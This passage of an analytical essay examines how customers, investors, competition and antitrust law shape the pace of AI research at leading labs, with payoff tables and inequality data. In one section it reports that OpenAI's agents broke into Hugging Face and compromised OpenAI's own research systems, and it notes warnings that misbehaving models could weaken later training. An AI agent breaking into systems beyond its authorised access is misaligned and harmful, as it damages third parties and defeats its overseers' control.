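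Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent the same day, wiping out $500 billion of market value. The company had spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the quarter, and its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its search business had grown less than analysts expected. Microsoft's shares had risen about 4 percent the evening before. It had spent $45.2 billion, less than analysts predicted, and its cloud business was growing fast. Investors seem willing to accept enormous spending on AI as long as they can see enough revenue from it.

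Alphabet's percentage fall was about nine times the effect of divestment by a tenth of all investors in the earlier example. Managers who watch their share price will therefore pay more attention to quarterly revenue than to a divestment campaign.

SOC has filed a proposal for Amazon's 2027 shareholder meeting that asks for a report on the company's returns from data centres, its own AI models and its investments in AI labs. The report would have to state how much future revenue Amazon would need to match its returns of the past ten years. SOC argues that shareholders are "flying blind" without better information. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, and over the past year it has spent $42.4 billion more than its business brought in.

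The proposal does not mention safety, but it could affect the pace of AI development more than many proposals that do. Amazon funds both OpenAI and Anthropic, and sells Anthropic computing power. If shareholders persuaded it to cut its capital spending by 10 percent, there would be $22 billion less for new data centres and other projects. If a report showed good returns, it could have the opposite effect by giving Amazon an argument for spending more.

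### Would a funding slump slow everyone down?

If investors lost confidence in AI profits, they would withdraw from careful and careless labs alike, regardless of their own views on safety. A general slump could therefore slow all the labs at once. No single lab wants to slow down alone, but each would risk less by doing so if its rivals were short of money too.

A slump could spread quickly through the companies that build data centres, because many of them rely on the same few tenants. If lenders began to doubt that Anthropic could pay the rent on its $321.4 billion of future leases, builders would struggle to borrow, and chip makers would lose orders. The hyperscalers could fill only part of the gap. Amazon, for example, already spends more than it earns, so it would have to draw on its savings or borrow to spend more.

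The slowdown might take years to reach the labs. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public. With the $117 billion from November, it has almost $250 billion, enough to cover more than three years of commitments at the current rate of $70.7 billion a year, even without revenue. Those payments are likely to grow, but so is revenue. South African borrowers in 1985 had no comparable reserves.

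Existing chips would also keep working, and a slump could make them cheaper to use. If a lab cut its computing budget from $50 billion to $40 billion while rental prices fell by 30 percent, the smaller budget would buy what used to cost $57 billion, or 14 percent more computing power than before. This works only for labs that can negotiate new prices. Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments to the three hyperscalers, but from early 2027 it could leave its contracts with SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that develops AI, at 90 days' notice. Those contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place.

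Withholding capital would not affect all labs equally. A lab that depends on its next funding round would suffer before Google DeepMind, whose parent company can pay for research with income from its other businesses. Some start-ups might close or sell themselves to a hyperscaler, leaving fewer labs in control of the most capable models. Governments that consider AI a strategic technology might also pay for research that private investors no longer wanted to fund.

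A slump would probably delay new data centres and therefore the largest future training runs, but it would not give labs a reason to be careful with the models they already had. Kahn warns that Anthropic's fixed computing bills would squeeze its margins if demand slowed. A lab that cannot reduce those bills has to cut other spending or increase revenue, and releasing its next model early could help with both.

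## How far customers' choices reach a lab's strategy

A lab that hurries a release to raise revenue is responding to its customers, at least indirectly. The researcher Matthew Barnett expects customers to influence AI much more deeply. He argues that companies usually give customers what they want, that they lose business to competitors if they don't, and that laws also constrain them. Barnett saw customer demand and law already affecting models such as GPT-4, and he thinks they will shape the values of future AI more than the personal values of lab leaders such as Altman will.

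Barnett expects AI to become more general little by little, with no clear moment when the "first" general AI appears. He was replying to people who picture AI development in two stages. In the first, AI is an ordinary commercial product shaped by markets and laws. In the second, a team builds a truly general AI, whose values depend almost entirely on what the team intends. Barnett would drop the second stage. On his view, people who want to influence AI should worry less about the morals of a few executives and more about markets and institutions.

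Barnett allows for some exceptions. Training AI is so expensive that a few firms may face little competition, a government might take over the industry, and developers might become rich enough to have great political power. He also assumes that engineers learn to make models reliably behave as intended. If they don't, neither customers nor developers will determine a model's values.

His argument is about how AI behaves, including product features and many safeguards. A lab could give its customers exactly the behaviour they want and still develop new models faster than most of them would like.

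There is good evidence that demand can also redirect research. In February 2025, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that writes and tests software with little supervision. By September it reported annualised revenue of more than $500 million from the product. OpenAI had launched its own coding agent, Codex, in May. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. Programmers probably account for much of the difference, which gives every other lab a reason to train its models for programming.

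Users can also change a lab's plans quickly when a rival has something better. In December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told OpenAI staff to postpone advertising and other projects so they could improve ChatGPT, The Wall Street Journal reported. Customers influenced what OpenAI worked on that month, but they were pushing it to move faster.

### Research paid for in advance

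A lab has to buy computing power and train a model before it can sell the model. Investors therefore fund research before anyone has seen its results, and customers judge it afterward. OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026 was about four times its revenue target for that year. Investors provided that money based on what they expected customers to buy later.

Anthropic has also committed to spending far ahead of its sales. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts its computing commitments at $895.4 billion. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level of $17.0 billion per quarter, it would take more than 13 years to cover them. Some of this capacity will serve customers rather than research, but Anthropic has to decide how much to order before it knows how many customers it will have.

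By Mowshowitz's figures, though, Anthropic had spent only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors by October 2026. Customers had therefore covered most of its costs, with help from the companies that own its data centres. If customers had bought much less, Anthropic would have had to slow down or spend its reserves.

Customers also influence investors, because a company's value depends on its expected sales. In late November Anthropic was worth about 24 times its annualised revenue. If that ratio stayed the same, a lasting loss of $1 billion a year in sales would lower its value by about $24 billion, slightly more than the $22 billion it would lose in the earlier example if a tenth of all investors refused to own its shares. So customers who spend $1 billion a year could affect Anthropic's access to capital about as much as a very large divestment campaign.

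Customers who leave a lab can influence its strategy through investors only if the investors expect the loss to last, and they might not if the customers left in protest over a single decision. Investors could also respond by demanding a better product sooner, even if the customers had left because the lab was moving too fast.

### One model for many purposes

A hospital that uses an AI model to summarise patient records may be using the same model as a programmer, a novelist and a hacker. The lab trains the model once and sells it to all of them, so the hospital helps to pay for abilities it never uses. This makes it difficult for customers to show a lab, through what they buy, which abilities to develop.

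Suppose training a new model costs $5 billion and makes it better at both programming and hacking. Customers would pay $8 billion for the programming ability alone, but only $7 billion if the hacking ability comes with it. The lab therefore makes a $2 billion profit. Its accounts show a successful product, but not that customers would have preferred one without the added hacking ability.

Finding a bug to fix it requires many of the same skills as finding one to exploit, so separating the two abilities may be impossible in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety framework. Customers could help pay for this ability without asking for it.

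Labs learn more from customers than they could from prices alone. They can count how often people use a model for programming or medical questions, and read users' ratings of its answers. Demand for separate products such as Codex shows which abilities people value most. Labs also sell smaller, cheaper models, so customers can refuse to pay for the most capable one.

Usage records cover only what existing models can do. They help a lab improve an ability people already use, but they are much less helpful for deciding whether to develop a dangerous new one, because an ability has to exist before customers can show they dislike it by not using it.

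### Models that labs use themselves

Labs also build models for their own researchers. The median researcher at OpenAI used AI worth about $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November. The figure had been just over $600 in mid-August. A ChatGPT subscriber who pays $20 a month would take ten years to spend $2,400. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users at OpenAI reached $23,000 a day.

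A thousand researchers at the median rate would use about $600 million worth of AI in a year of 250 working days. That is little more than 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and the real cost is probably lower, because the prices customers pay include a profit margin. No outside customer has to approve this use, but customer demand still affects it when computing power is scarce, because the lab then gives up sales to keep capacity for its researchers.

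By August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 working days from its agents for every day its people worked. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents had a success rate of 79 percent at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs models for users. People still chose the research priorities and decided which models to scale up, pause or release.

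Anthropic has gone at least as far. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to Fortune (2026). In the second quarter, contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of each Anthropic researcher. Output rises more slowly than code because programming is only part of the job. If output rose with the square root of the amount of code, for example, eight times the code would mean 2.8 times the output. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

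METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of what internal use of AI achieves. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. For example, if the pace had risen from 10 to 20 points a year on a test, AI would account for 8 of the extra 10 points.

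The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Results on well-defined tasks may also be a poor guide to messier work. METR was still confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing for another year.

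Customers could not have discovered much of this from the products. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include unreleased models. Anthropic also withheld most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That reason is understandable in a race and may be a good one for safety, but withholding the evidence leaves customers with even less information about the research they are paying for.

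Internal use also weakens Barnett's case against a second stage of AI development. Even if AI improves gradually, the most capable model at any moment may be used inside a lab for months before anyone can buy it. During that time it can help train its successor, and its developers decide how it should behave without having to compete for customers.

Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". It warned that misbehaving models could introduce weaknesses into the training of later ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that hand hours of work to other agents. The next step might be "closing the loop", when agents can build and train models themselves.

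Investors have some influence over this plan because Anthropic needs their capital, but they have not objected much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Eight days later, investors paid more for its shares than the company had planned to ask. They may have liked the plan or simply tolerated it.

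### Why a lab won't slow down alone

A lab that wants to slow down may fear losing customers to its rivals. Suppose two labs share a market worth $100 billion in profit. If they develop new models at the same pace, each earns $50 billion. If only one slows down, it earns $25 billion and its rival earns $75 billion. Each lab that goes fast also makes an accident more likely, which lowers both labs' expected profits by $10 billion each. The table shows their expected profits in billions of dollars.

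| | Lab B slows down | Lab B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 15, B: 65 |
| Lab A goes fast | A: 65, B: 15 | A: 30, B: 30 |

If B slows down, A earns $65 billion by going fast and $50 billion by slowing down. If B goes fast, A earns $30 billion by going fast and $15 billion by slowing down. Going fast earns A $15 billion more in either case, and the same is true for B, so both go fast and earn $30 billion each. Each would have earned $50 billion if both had slowed down, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

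Customers could change the outcome by taking more than $15 billion of profit away from any lab that goes fast, but they would have to do so even when that lab had the better model. Egan and colleagues' card data suggest that customers tend to follow the better model.

A lab would also slow down alone if its expected accident costs from going fast exceeded the $25 billion it would gain from its rival. But harm to other people counts towards those costs only if the lab has to pay for it.

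Real labs may have more room for caution than these two. A lab might lose very few customers over a short delay, and labs that compete for years can reward each other's restraint. But a delay sets a lab back further when labs use their own models to speed up research. If two labs each improve by 10 points a year, one that pauses for six months falls 5 points behind. If AI doubles the pace, the same pause leaves it 10 points behind, and its rival has a stronger model to help with the next round of research.

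### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

Lab leaders who called for a slower pace in 2026 mostly wanted it to apply to the whole industry. Fortune reported that in June, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, its policy staff Marina Favaro and Jack Clark urged an industry-wide pause. The Miami Herald quotes more cautious wording from the company, which said the world should keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". OpenAI had also described slowing down as a possible decision for "the whole field".

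In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to introduce mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). He argued that no lab had solved the problem of controlling its models well enough to keep scaling them at full speed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that OpenAI had released a new model three days earlier.

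A lab that releases a model and then asks for a slower pace may be hypocritical, but a sincere lab in the table would do the same, because each lab prefers slowing down together to racing but loses money if it slows down first. An insincere lab would also make this request, since it risks little by asking for a rule that may never come. When METR published its findings in November, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, amid these calls for a slowdown.

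Amodei also called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Labs might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would restrict internal use, which customers cannot control. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies benefit from the rules meant to restrain them.

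On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, soon after the companies' leaders publicly supported slowing AI development. The subscribers claimed that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Some customers want slower development, but these subscribers asked a court to protect them from it.

US competition law generally favours the second group. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without asking whether it had good effects. The National Society of Professional Engineers had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument, ruling that competitors cannot defend such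 an agreement by claiming that competition itself harms the public.

Regulators have good reason to distrust agreements between competitors to delay a technology. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. By agreeing to slow their research, the companies had allegedly all avoided an expense while the public breathed dirtier air. They settled the case without admitting guilt.

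A court would have trouble telling a sincere agreement between AI labs to slow down from a cartel meant to raise prices. In the table, slowing down together raises each lab's profit from $30 billion to $50 billion. The increase comes entirely from fewer accidents, but a cartel that raised prices could produce the same profits. The court would have to estimate the risk of a disaster to tell the two apart, and labs know more about that risk than judges do.

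Labs can still respond to public demand individually. Courts do not infer an illegal agreement merely because competitors behave alike, so two labs may both slow down if each decides independently. But the table shows why an independent decision is unattractive. Each lab could solve this by promising to slow down if the other does, but that is also what a competitor would say to propose an illegal agreement.

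Suppose two labs agreed to delay a model by six months, and a court valued the missing improvement at $2 a month for each of 100 million subscribers. The damages would be $1.2 billion, which US law would triple to $3.6 billion. Even labs that expected to win such a case might prefer not to discuss their release dates with each other.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver of competition law so that labs could hold safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. A promise by officials not to sue would not stop customers from suing, so full protection would probably require an act of Congress. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

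Labs may lawfully join in asking Congress for a rule, even one that would limit competition, because the law protects joint appeals to the government. This gives lab leaders another reason to call for legislation instead of negotiating a slowdown themselves. People who want a slower pace then need to persuade legislators, and cancelling a subscription is an indirect way to do that.

### Which decisions changed under pressure

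The table compares eight decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic. An event that came before a decision did not necessarily cause it, so some of the answers are uncertain.

| Decision | Kind | What came before | Did customers or investors cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws a flattering version of GPT-4o, 2025 | Product feature | Complaints from users | Yes, within a week |
| OpenAI brings back GPT-4o, 2025 | Product feature | Protests from users | Yes |
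| Anthropic loosens its terms for national security customers, 2025 | Safeguard | Requests from the government | Yes, and it removed restrictions |
| Anthropic keeps its last two restrictions on the Pentagon, 2026 | Safeguard | The threat of losing billions of dollars | No, it resisted its customer |
| OpenAI adds limits to its Pentagon contract, 2026 | Safeguard | A boycott and bad publicity | Probably in part |
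| Both labs develop coding agents, from 2025 | Research direction | Strong demand from programmers | In part, but the labs also wanted them |
| Anthropic plans to automate its research, 2026 | Research pace and direction | Competition and its own strategy | No sign of it, though investors paid for it |
| OpenAI pauses some training, 2026 | Research pace | A break-in by its own agents | No sign of it |

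Customers had the clearest effect on product features. They also led labs to change safeguards, sometimes by weakening them. In the decisions examined here, no lab slowed its research in response to customers or investors. These decisions are not a random sample, however, and labs announce product changes much more often than changes to research plans. A lab could have dropped a project because customers disliked the idea without outsiders knowing.

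Coding agents are less convincing evidence of customers' power than they seem, because a lab that hopes to automate its own research would want them anyway. A better test is a trait that customers want but that doesn't help a lab's research. GPT-4o's friendly manner is close to such a trait, and users won it back for only about six months, while OpenAI's next models kept improving at programming.

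OpenAI's pause is the clearest documented case of a lab slowing its research. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research systems. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the latest models it planned to release. Much of the Astra training during the pause was intended to test new safeguards. OpenAI may also have worried about its reputation with customers, but it gave security as the reason.

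Training for Astra slowed again in August, when OpenAI restricted the model because of its possible cyber capabilities. Within a week, the number of GPUs used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. The number used for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that of every 100 GPUs, about 25 were originally used for Astra-class models and 75 for other models. Astra-class models lost about 15 and the others gained about 13, so the total fell by only about 2.

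A customer campaign that persuaded a lab to restrict one dangerous model could have the same result. The restriction would be a real safeguard, since fewer people would work with the model and security would be stricter. But most of the computing power would move to other research, and the lab would not need customers' approval for any of it.

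## Whose preferences count when money is the vote

Customers and investors have changed some decisions at the leading labs. If every penny gives a right of vote, as Fetter wrote, each person's influence is proportional to the money they can spend or invest. This dollar-weighted influence is unequal among customers and far more unequal among shareholders.

### Two American households

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks households what they spend. In 2024 the tenth with the highest incomes did 23 percent of the spending and the bottom half did less than 30 percent, as Horwich (2026) reports in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* Dividing each group's percentage by its size gives the gap between two average households:

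(23 / 10) / (30 / 50) = 3.8.

A household in the top tenth therefore spends at least 3.8 times as much as one in the bottom half. Moody's Analytics, a financial research firm, estimates that the gap is much larger. It attributes more than 45 percent of spending to the top tenth and only 23 percent to the bottom 60 percent, so a household in the top group spends about 12 times as much as one in the bottom group.

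Both figures have serious weaknesses. The government survey captures less than 60 percent of the consumer spending in the national accounts, and probably misses much of what billionaires spend. Moody's estimates how much each group saves and counts the rest of its income as spending, so any error in the savings estimate also affects the spending figure. Its chief economist, Mark Zandi, told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that he trusts the trend more than the levels. Even the trend is uncertain, because a government method that combines the survey with the national accounts put the top tenth's share at 25.7 percent in 2023, slightly less than in 2000.

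Share ownership is far more concentrated. The richest 1 percent of households owned $28.3 trillion of shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). The next 9 percent owned $20.9 trillion, by the Federal Reserve's count. A Yahoo Finance article, which the forum user marcus reposted in *Richest 1% Has More Than The 90% At The Bottom, In USA*, puts the top tenth's portion of the total at more than 87 percent. The bottom half owned 1.1 percent, according to the Federal Reserve. The ratio between two average households is

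(87 / 10) / (1.1 / 50) = 395.

With roughly 134 million households, that is an average of about $3.7 million for a household in the top tenth and $9,300 for one in the bottom half. These figures leave out shares in workplace pension plans, and including them would narrow the gap somewhat. Ownership is also very unequal within the top tenth. The richest thousandth of households owned $13.3 trillion by the Federal Reserve's figures, more than 20 times as much as the bottom half.

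| Channel | Top-tenth household | Bottom-half household | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending (government survey) | 2.3 times the average | Less than 0.6 times the average | At least 3.8 |
| Spending (Moody's) | More than 4.5 times the average | Less than 0.4 times the average | About 12 or more |
| Shares | 8.7 times the average | 0.02 times the average | About 395 |
| Ballot box | One vote per adult | One vote per adult | 1 |

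The spending figures rank households by income and the share figures rank them by wealth, so the groups overlap only partly. A retired couple with a large portfolio and a modest pension could be in the top tenth by wealth and the bottom half by income.

The gap is smaller for chatbot subscriptions than it is in the table. A household that spends twelve times as much as another doesn't need twelve subscriptions, and each $20 counts the same whoever pays it. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, whose managers answer to their owners. Large shareholders therefore have some indirect influence over most spending on Claude too.

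Elections are also less equal than they look, because most voters cannot afford large political donations. OpenAI's president, for example, gave $12.5 million to a political group.

AI's commercial success has made investors' influence more unequal. Between the end of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the value of the richest 1 percent's shares rose by $4.2 trillion, almost seven times everything the bottom half owned. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) attributes the rally to AI. People who invested in AI early now have more money to influence its development.

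### Foreigners, the poor and the unborn

The differences between countries are even larger. By World Bank figures, the United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and roughly 30 percent of its household spending, while India has about 18 percent of the people and 4 percent of the spending. A $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, which is less than half a percent of what the average American spends and about 15 percent of what the average Indian spends. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a plan in India for about $4.60 a month. That let many more people subscribe, but each brings in less than a quarter as much revenue as an American on the $20 plan.

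A small country can have a great deal of influence as an investor. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, although Norwegians make up only 0.07 percent of the world's population.

Some people have no influence as buyers or investors. Hundreds of millions are too poor to pay for AI or own shares, and future people cannot buy anything yet. Others could pay for AI but never use it, and it still affects them, for example when a bank uses a model to turn down their loan application or a data centre opens next door. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven of the world's people.

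Elections would also leave out some of these people, because future people and foreigners can't vote. A Brazilian who dislikes Anthropic's conduct can cancel her subscription, but she can't vote for the American senators who could regulate the company. Even a small influence as a customer may be more than American democracy gives her.

### Buchanan's defence of choosing with money

The economist James Buchanan compared shopping with voting in *Individual Choice in Voting and the Market* (1954). He thought the slogan "one dollar, one vote" drew attention to unequal incomes and hid other differences between shopping and voting, which would remain even if everybody had the same amount to spend.

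Minorities often do better in a market than in a vote. A shopper who chooses rye bread gets it, but a voter cannot know which side will win and may have to live with a result she voted against. When Altman promised a ChatGPT that would use many emojis only for people who wanted them, he could satisfy users with opposite tastes, whereas a referendum on emojis would have disappointed one side.

A shopper who spends $20 on a chatbot also gives up whatever else the $20 would have bought, so she has a reason to think about what the chatbot is worth to her. A voter can support an expensive project without considering the cost, because her vote will rarely decide the result and somebody else may pay. The amount people will give up shows how much they care, whereas a majority vote counts mild and strong preferences equally.

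Buchanan allowed an exception for products that are worth making only if enough people buy them. When too few people buy one, the few who do can't keep it on sale. The remaining fans of GPT-4o were in this position when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT.

Buchanan also knew that people's spending depends on what those around them do. In a passage that the blogger DBx (2017) highlights, he distinguished the urge to conform from the "direct and unavoidable coercion" of a collective decision. The distinction is less clear for a programmer whose colleagues all use AI. No law requires her to subscribe, but she may lose her job if she works at half their speed.

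In *Democracy and People over Profit*, the philosopher James Otteson (2021) argues that the principle behind democracy also supports markets, because if people are equal moral agents who can be trusted with a vote, they can be trusted to decide what to buy. This is a good reason not to let a majority choose everyone's chatbot, but a weaker reason to accept that one person's choices count 395 times as much as another's.

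Buchanan did not think markets were always better. People choose differently when they know they are choosing for everybody. One of his examples is a businessman who puts up a billboard but votes to ban all billboards. He may think the town would look better without them, or expect to gain if his competitors' signs come down along with his own. A lab that races its rivals while asking for a law to slow every lab is doing much the same thing.

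Buchanan also conceded that unequal power can make a market unacceptable. He proposed that voters first decide how much to redistribute, and then separately decide which choices to leave to the market. If voters can make incomes more equal, people who object only to the inequality have no further reason to prefer voting to the market.

### One pace for everyone

The advantages Buchanan described depend on people being able to choose different things. A user can have a cheerful chatbot while her neighbour has a terse one, but everyone gets the same pace of AI research, including people who wanted a different one.

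A purchase shows little about how much the buyer cares about the pace of AI development. A subscriber might give up a year's income if that would slow research, yet keep her subscription because cancelling it would not.

Economists still have good reason to want to measure how much people care. Suppose 60 people want fast research and would each gain $10 from it, while 40 want slow research and would each gain $100. A majority vote produces fast research, which gives the winners a total of $600 and costs the losers $4,000. If everyone honestly offered what their preferred result was worth to them, the slow side would win.

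Now suppose the 40 people are poor and can afford only $10 each. They offer $400 in total, and the fast side wins with $600. The 40 people care as much as they did before, but their offers no longer reflect it. Money can be a good measure of how strongly people care only when they have similar amounts of money.

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, suggests a way to decide which choices people should make together. A person bears external costs when others' actions harm her, and decision-making costs when she spends time and effort reaching an agreement. Buchanan and Tullock give wearing red underwear as an example of a choice to leave to individuals, since it presumably harms nobody else.

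A chatbot's tone is close to this example, and a public debate about every setting would waste a lot of time. The pace of research is at the other extreme. A serious accident could harm billions of people who had no part in the decision, so even a slow and tiresome political process may be justified. Voters don't need to set the pace themselves, since they can elect legislators who write rules and appoint people to enforce them.

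The philosopher Debra Satz (2023) uses a market in votes to test the idea that people should be free to make any deal that benefits both sides. If a citizen who doesn't care about an election sold their vote to one who cares a great deal, both would be better off. Satz objects that the sale would distort the norm of one person, one vote, even if both were well informed and equally rich. Her argument is not an objection to selling AI, because a chatbot subscription is not a vote. But if the pace of AI is a matter for citizens to decide as equals, her argument is a reason not to let spending decide it.

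### When consumers act like legislators

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to markets for some goods even when everyone can afford them. In *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (1990), she set out to explain which goods belong in a market. According to Pomona College's *Anderson’s criticism of markets*, she considers it typical of markets that people deal with each other impersonally and for their own benefit, that sellers supply what buyers want without asking why, and that dissatisfied buyers leave instead of arguing.

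Expressing a preference by buying or leaving works for goods like bread, but the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks it damages political goods such as public parks and schools. Parents who can only move their child elsewhere lose the chance to decide with other citizens what a school should teach. By the same reasoning, a person who cancels ChatGPT gives up her influence as a customer without having to explain her view of AI to people who disagree.

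A defender of markets could answer that leaving protects people whom nobody listens to. A user can stop using a product that invades her privacy without having to persuade anyone. That is a good answer for privacy, but it doesn't help someone who fears the research itself, because she remains exposed to its consequences after she leaves.

Waheed Hussain raised a different problem in 2012, when he asked whether ethical consumerism is a form of vigilantism. People who boycott a company to change its behaviour are trying to impose a rule on others without going through a legislature. Boycotters may be right to oppose AI surveillance, but other consumers could use the same method to make pharmacies stop selling the morning-after pill. The side with more money has the advantage in both cases.

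Hussain accepted some such campaigns and set six conditions for them, which Fink and Schubert quote in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*. The table applies these conditions to QuitGPT.

| Hussain's condition | Did QuitGPT meet it? |
|---|---|
| It deprives nobody of basic liberties | Debatable, since it put pressure on a company over its president's political donation |
| It advances a reasonable view of the common good | Yes, at least in opposing surveillance |
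| The formal democratic process has not already dealt with the issue | Doubtful for donations, more plausible for AI surveillance |
| Its process is representative and deliberative | Probably not, since activists chose the demands |
| It produces standards that could become law | In part, since a legislature could limit surveillance |
| It raises awareness and, if necessary, seeks a place on the legislative agenda | It certainly raised awareness |

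QuitGPT does not clearly meet Hussain's conditions. But someone who left ChatGPT only because she disliked its long-winded answers did not have to meet them. Hussain exempted purchases based on price and quality because they make markets efficient, which benefits nearly everyone.

Fink and Schubert think this exemption makes his position untenable. A boycotter who broke the conditions could make her conduct acceptable by ceasing to care about surveillance and choosing the best value. Ordinary purchases also change society, as Hussain accepted. Programmers who bought Claude Code because it worked well probably did more to direct AI research than everyone who joined QuitGPT. If influence over society requires a democratic justification, their purchases need one more than the boycott does. And buying a product for its quality doesn't necessarily leave society better off when the product harms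 third parties.

*Commercial Boycotting and Conscientious Breach of Contract* (Mills and Saprai, 2018) sets out the standard defence of boycotts, which is that nobody has to buy from a company, so refusing to buy can't be wrong. This argument works well for one household, but it is less convincing when a large cloud provider refuses to supply a lab unless the lab adopts the provider's preferred policies, because the lab may have no other supplier.

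In *Consumption and Social Change*, Nicole Hassoun argues that Hussain puts too much weight on procedure. She would let people use their purchases to bring about changes that really are good, as long as they respect other moral limits. Waiting for a legislature can be disastrous when the damage is permanent, as when loggers cut down an ancient forest. A lab could likewise release a dangerous model before Congress passes any law.

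She requires that the change actually be good, not just that people sincerely believe it is. This is awkward to apply to AI, because people who want slower research expect it to prevent disasters, while their opponents expect it to delay cures. Each side can claim to meet her requirement, and neither can prove that the other doesn't.

### Results that nobody chose

Hussain's later book, *Living with the Invisible Hand*, is more about markets as a whole than about boycotts. He argued that markets draw people into patterns of behaviour in ways that bypass their judgment about those patterns. Franklin-Hall (2025) explains the idea in *Freedom and the Invisible Hand* with one of Hussain's examples. A gym teacher who wants his students to run could order them to, or he could organise a football match and give the winners better grades. In the match, everyone runs a lot because the other team does,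 whether or not anyone thinks so much running is worthwhile.

Lab leaders are in a similar position when they call for a slower pace but keep releasing models. Hussain thought that markets limit even corporate executives' freedom, and the race between the labs is a good example. Franklin-Hall points out that when the other team in a match runs, it changes what a player must do to win but doesn't order the player to do anything. This suggests changing the rules for all the labs instead of telling one lab to slow down.

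Michael Fuerstein adds in *Contesting the Market* that markets are hard to hold to account because they have no intentions. Voters can ask a minister to justify her decision and remove her if they dislike the answer. They can also question a lab's chief executive, but he can truthfully reply that a slower lab would lose customers. No one is responsible for the competition as a whole, though regulators could be if a legislature gave them that job.

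### If people earn less from their work

Most households depend mainly on wages, so AI that replaced workers would change which buyers have influence. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits for US employees made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income from everything the country produces. That put 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees' share was below half, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026).

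The fall in labour's share of income is weak evidence about AI, because the share had been drifting down since about 2000, long before chatbots, and can fall whenever profits grow quickly. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown only 2.1 percent from a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years.

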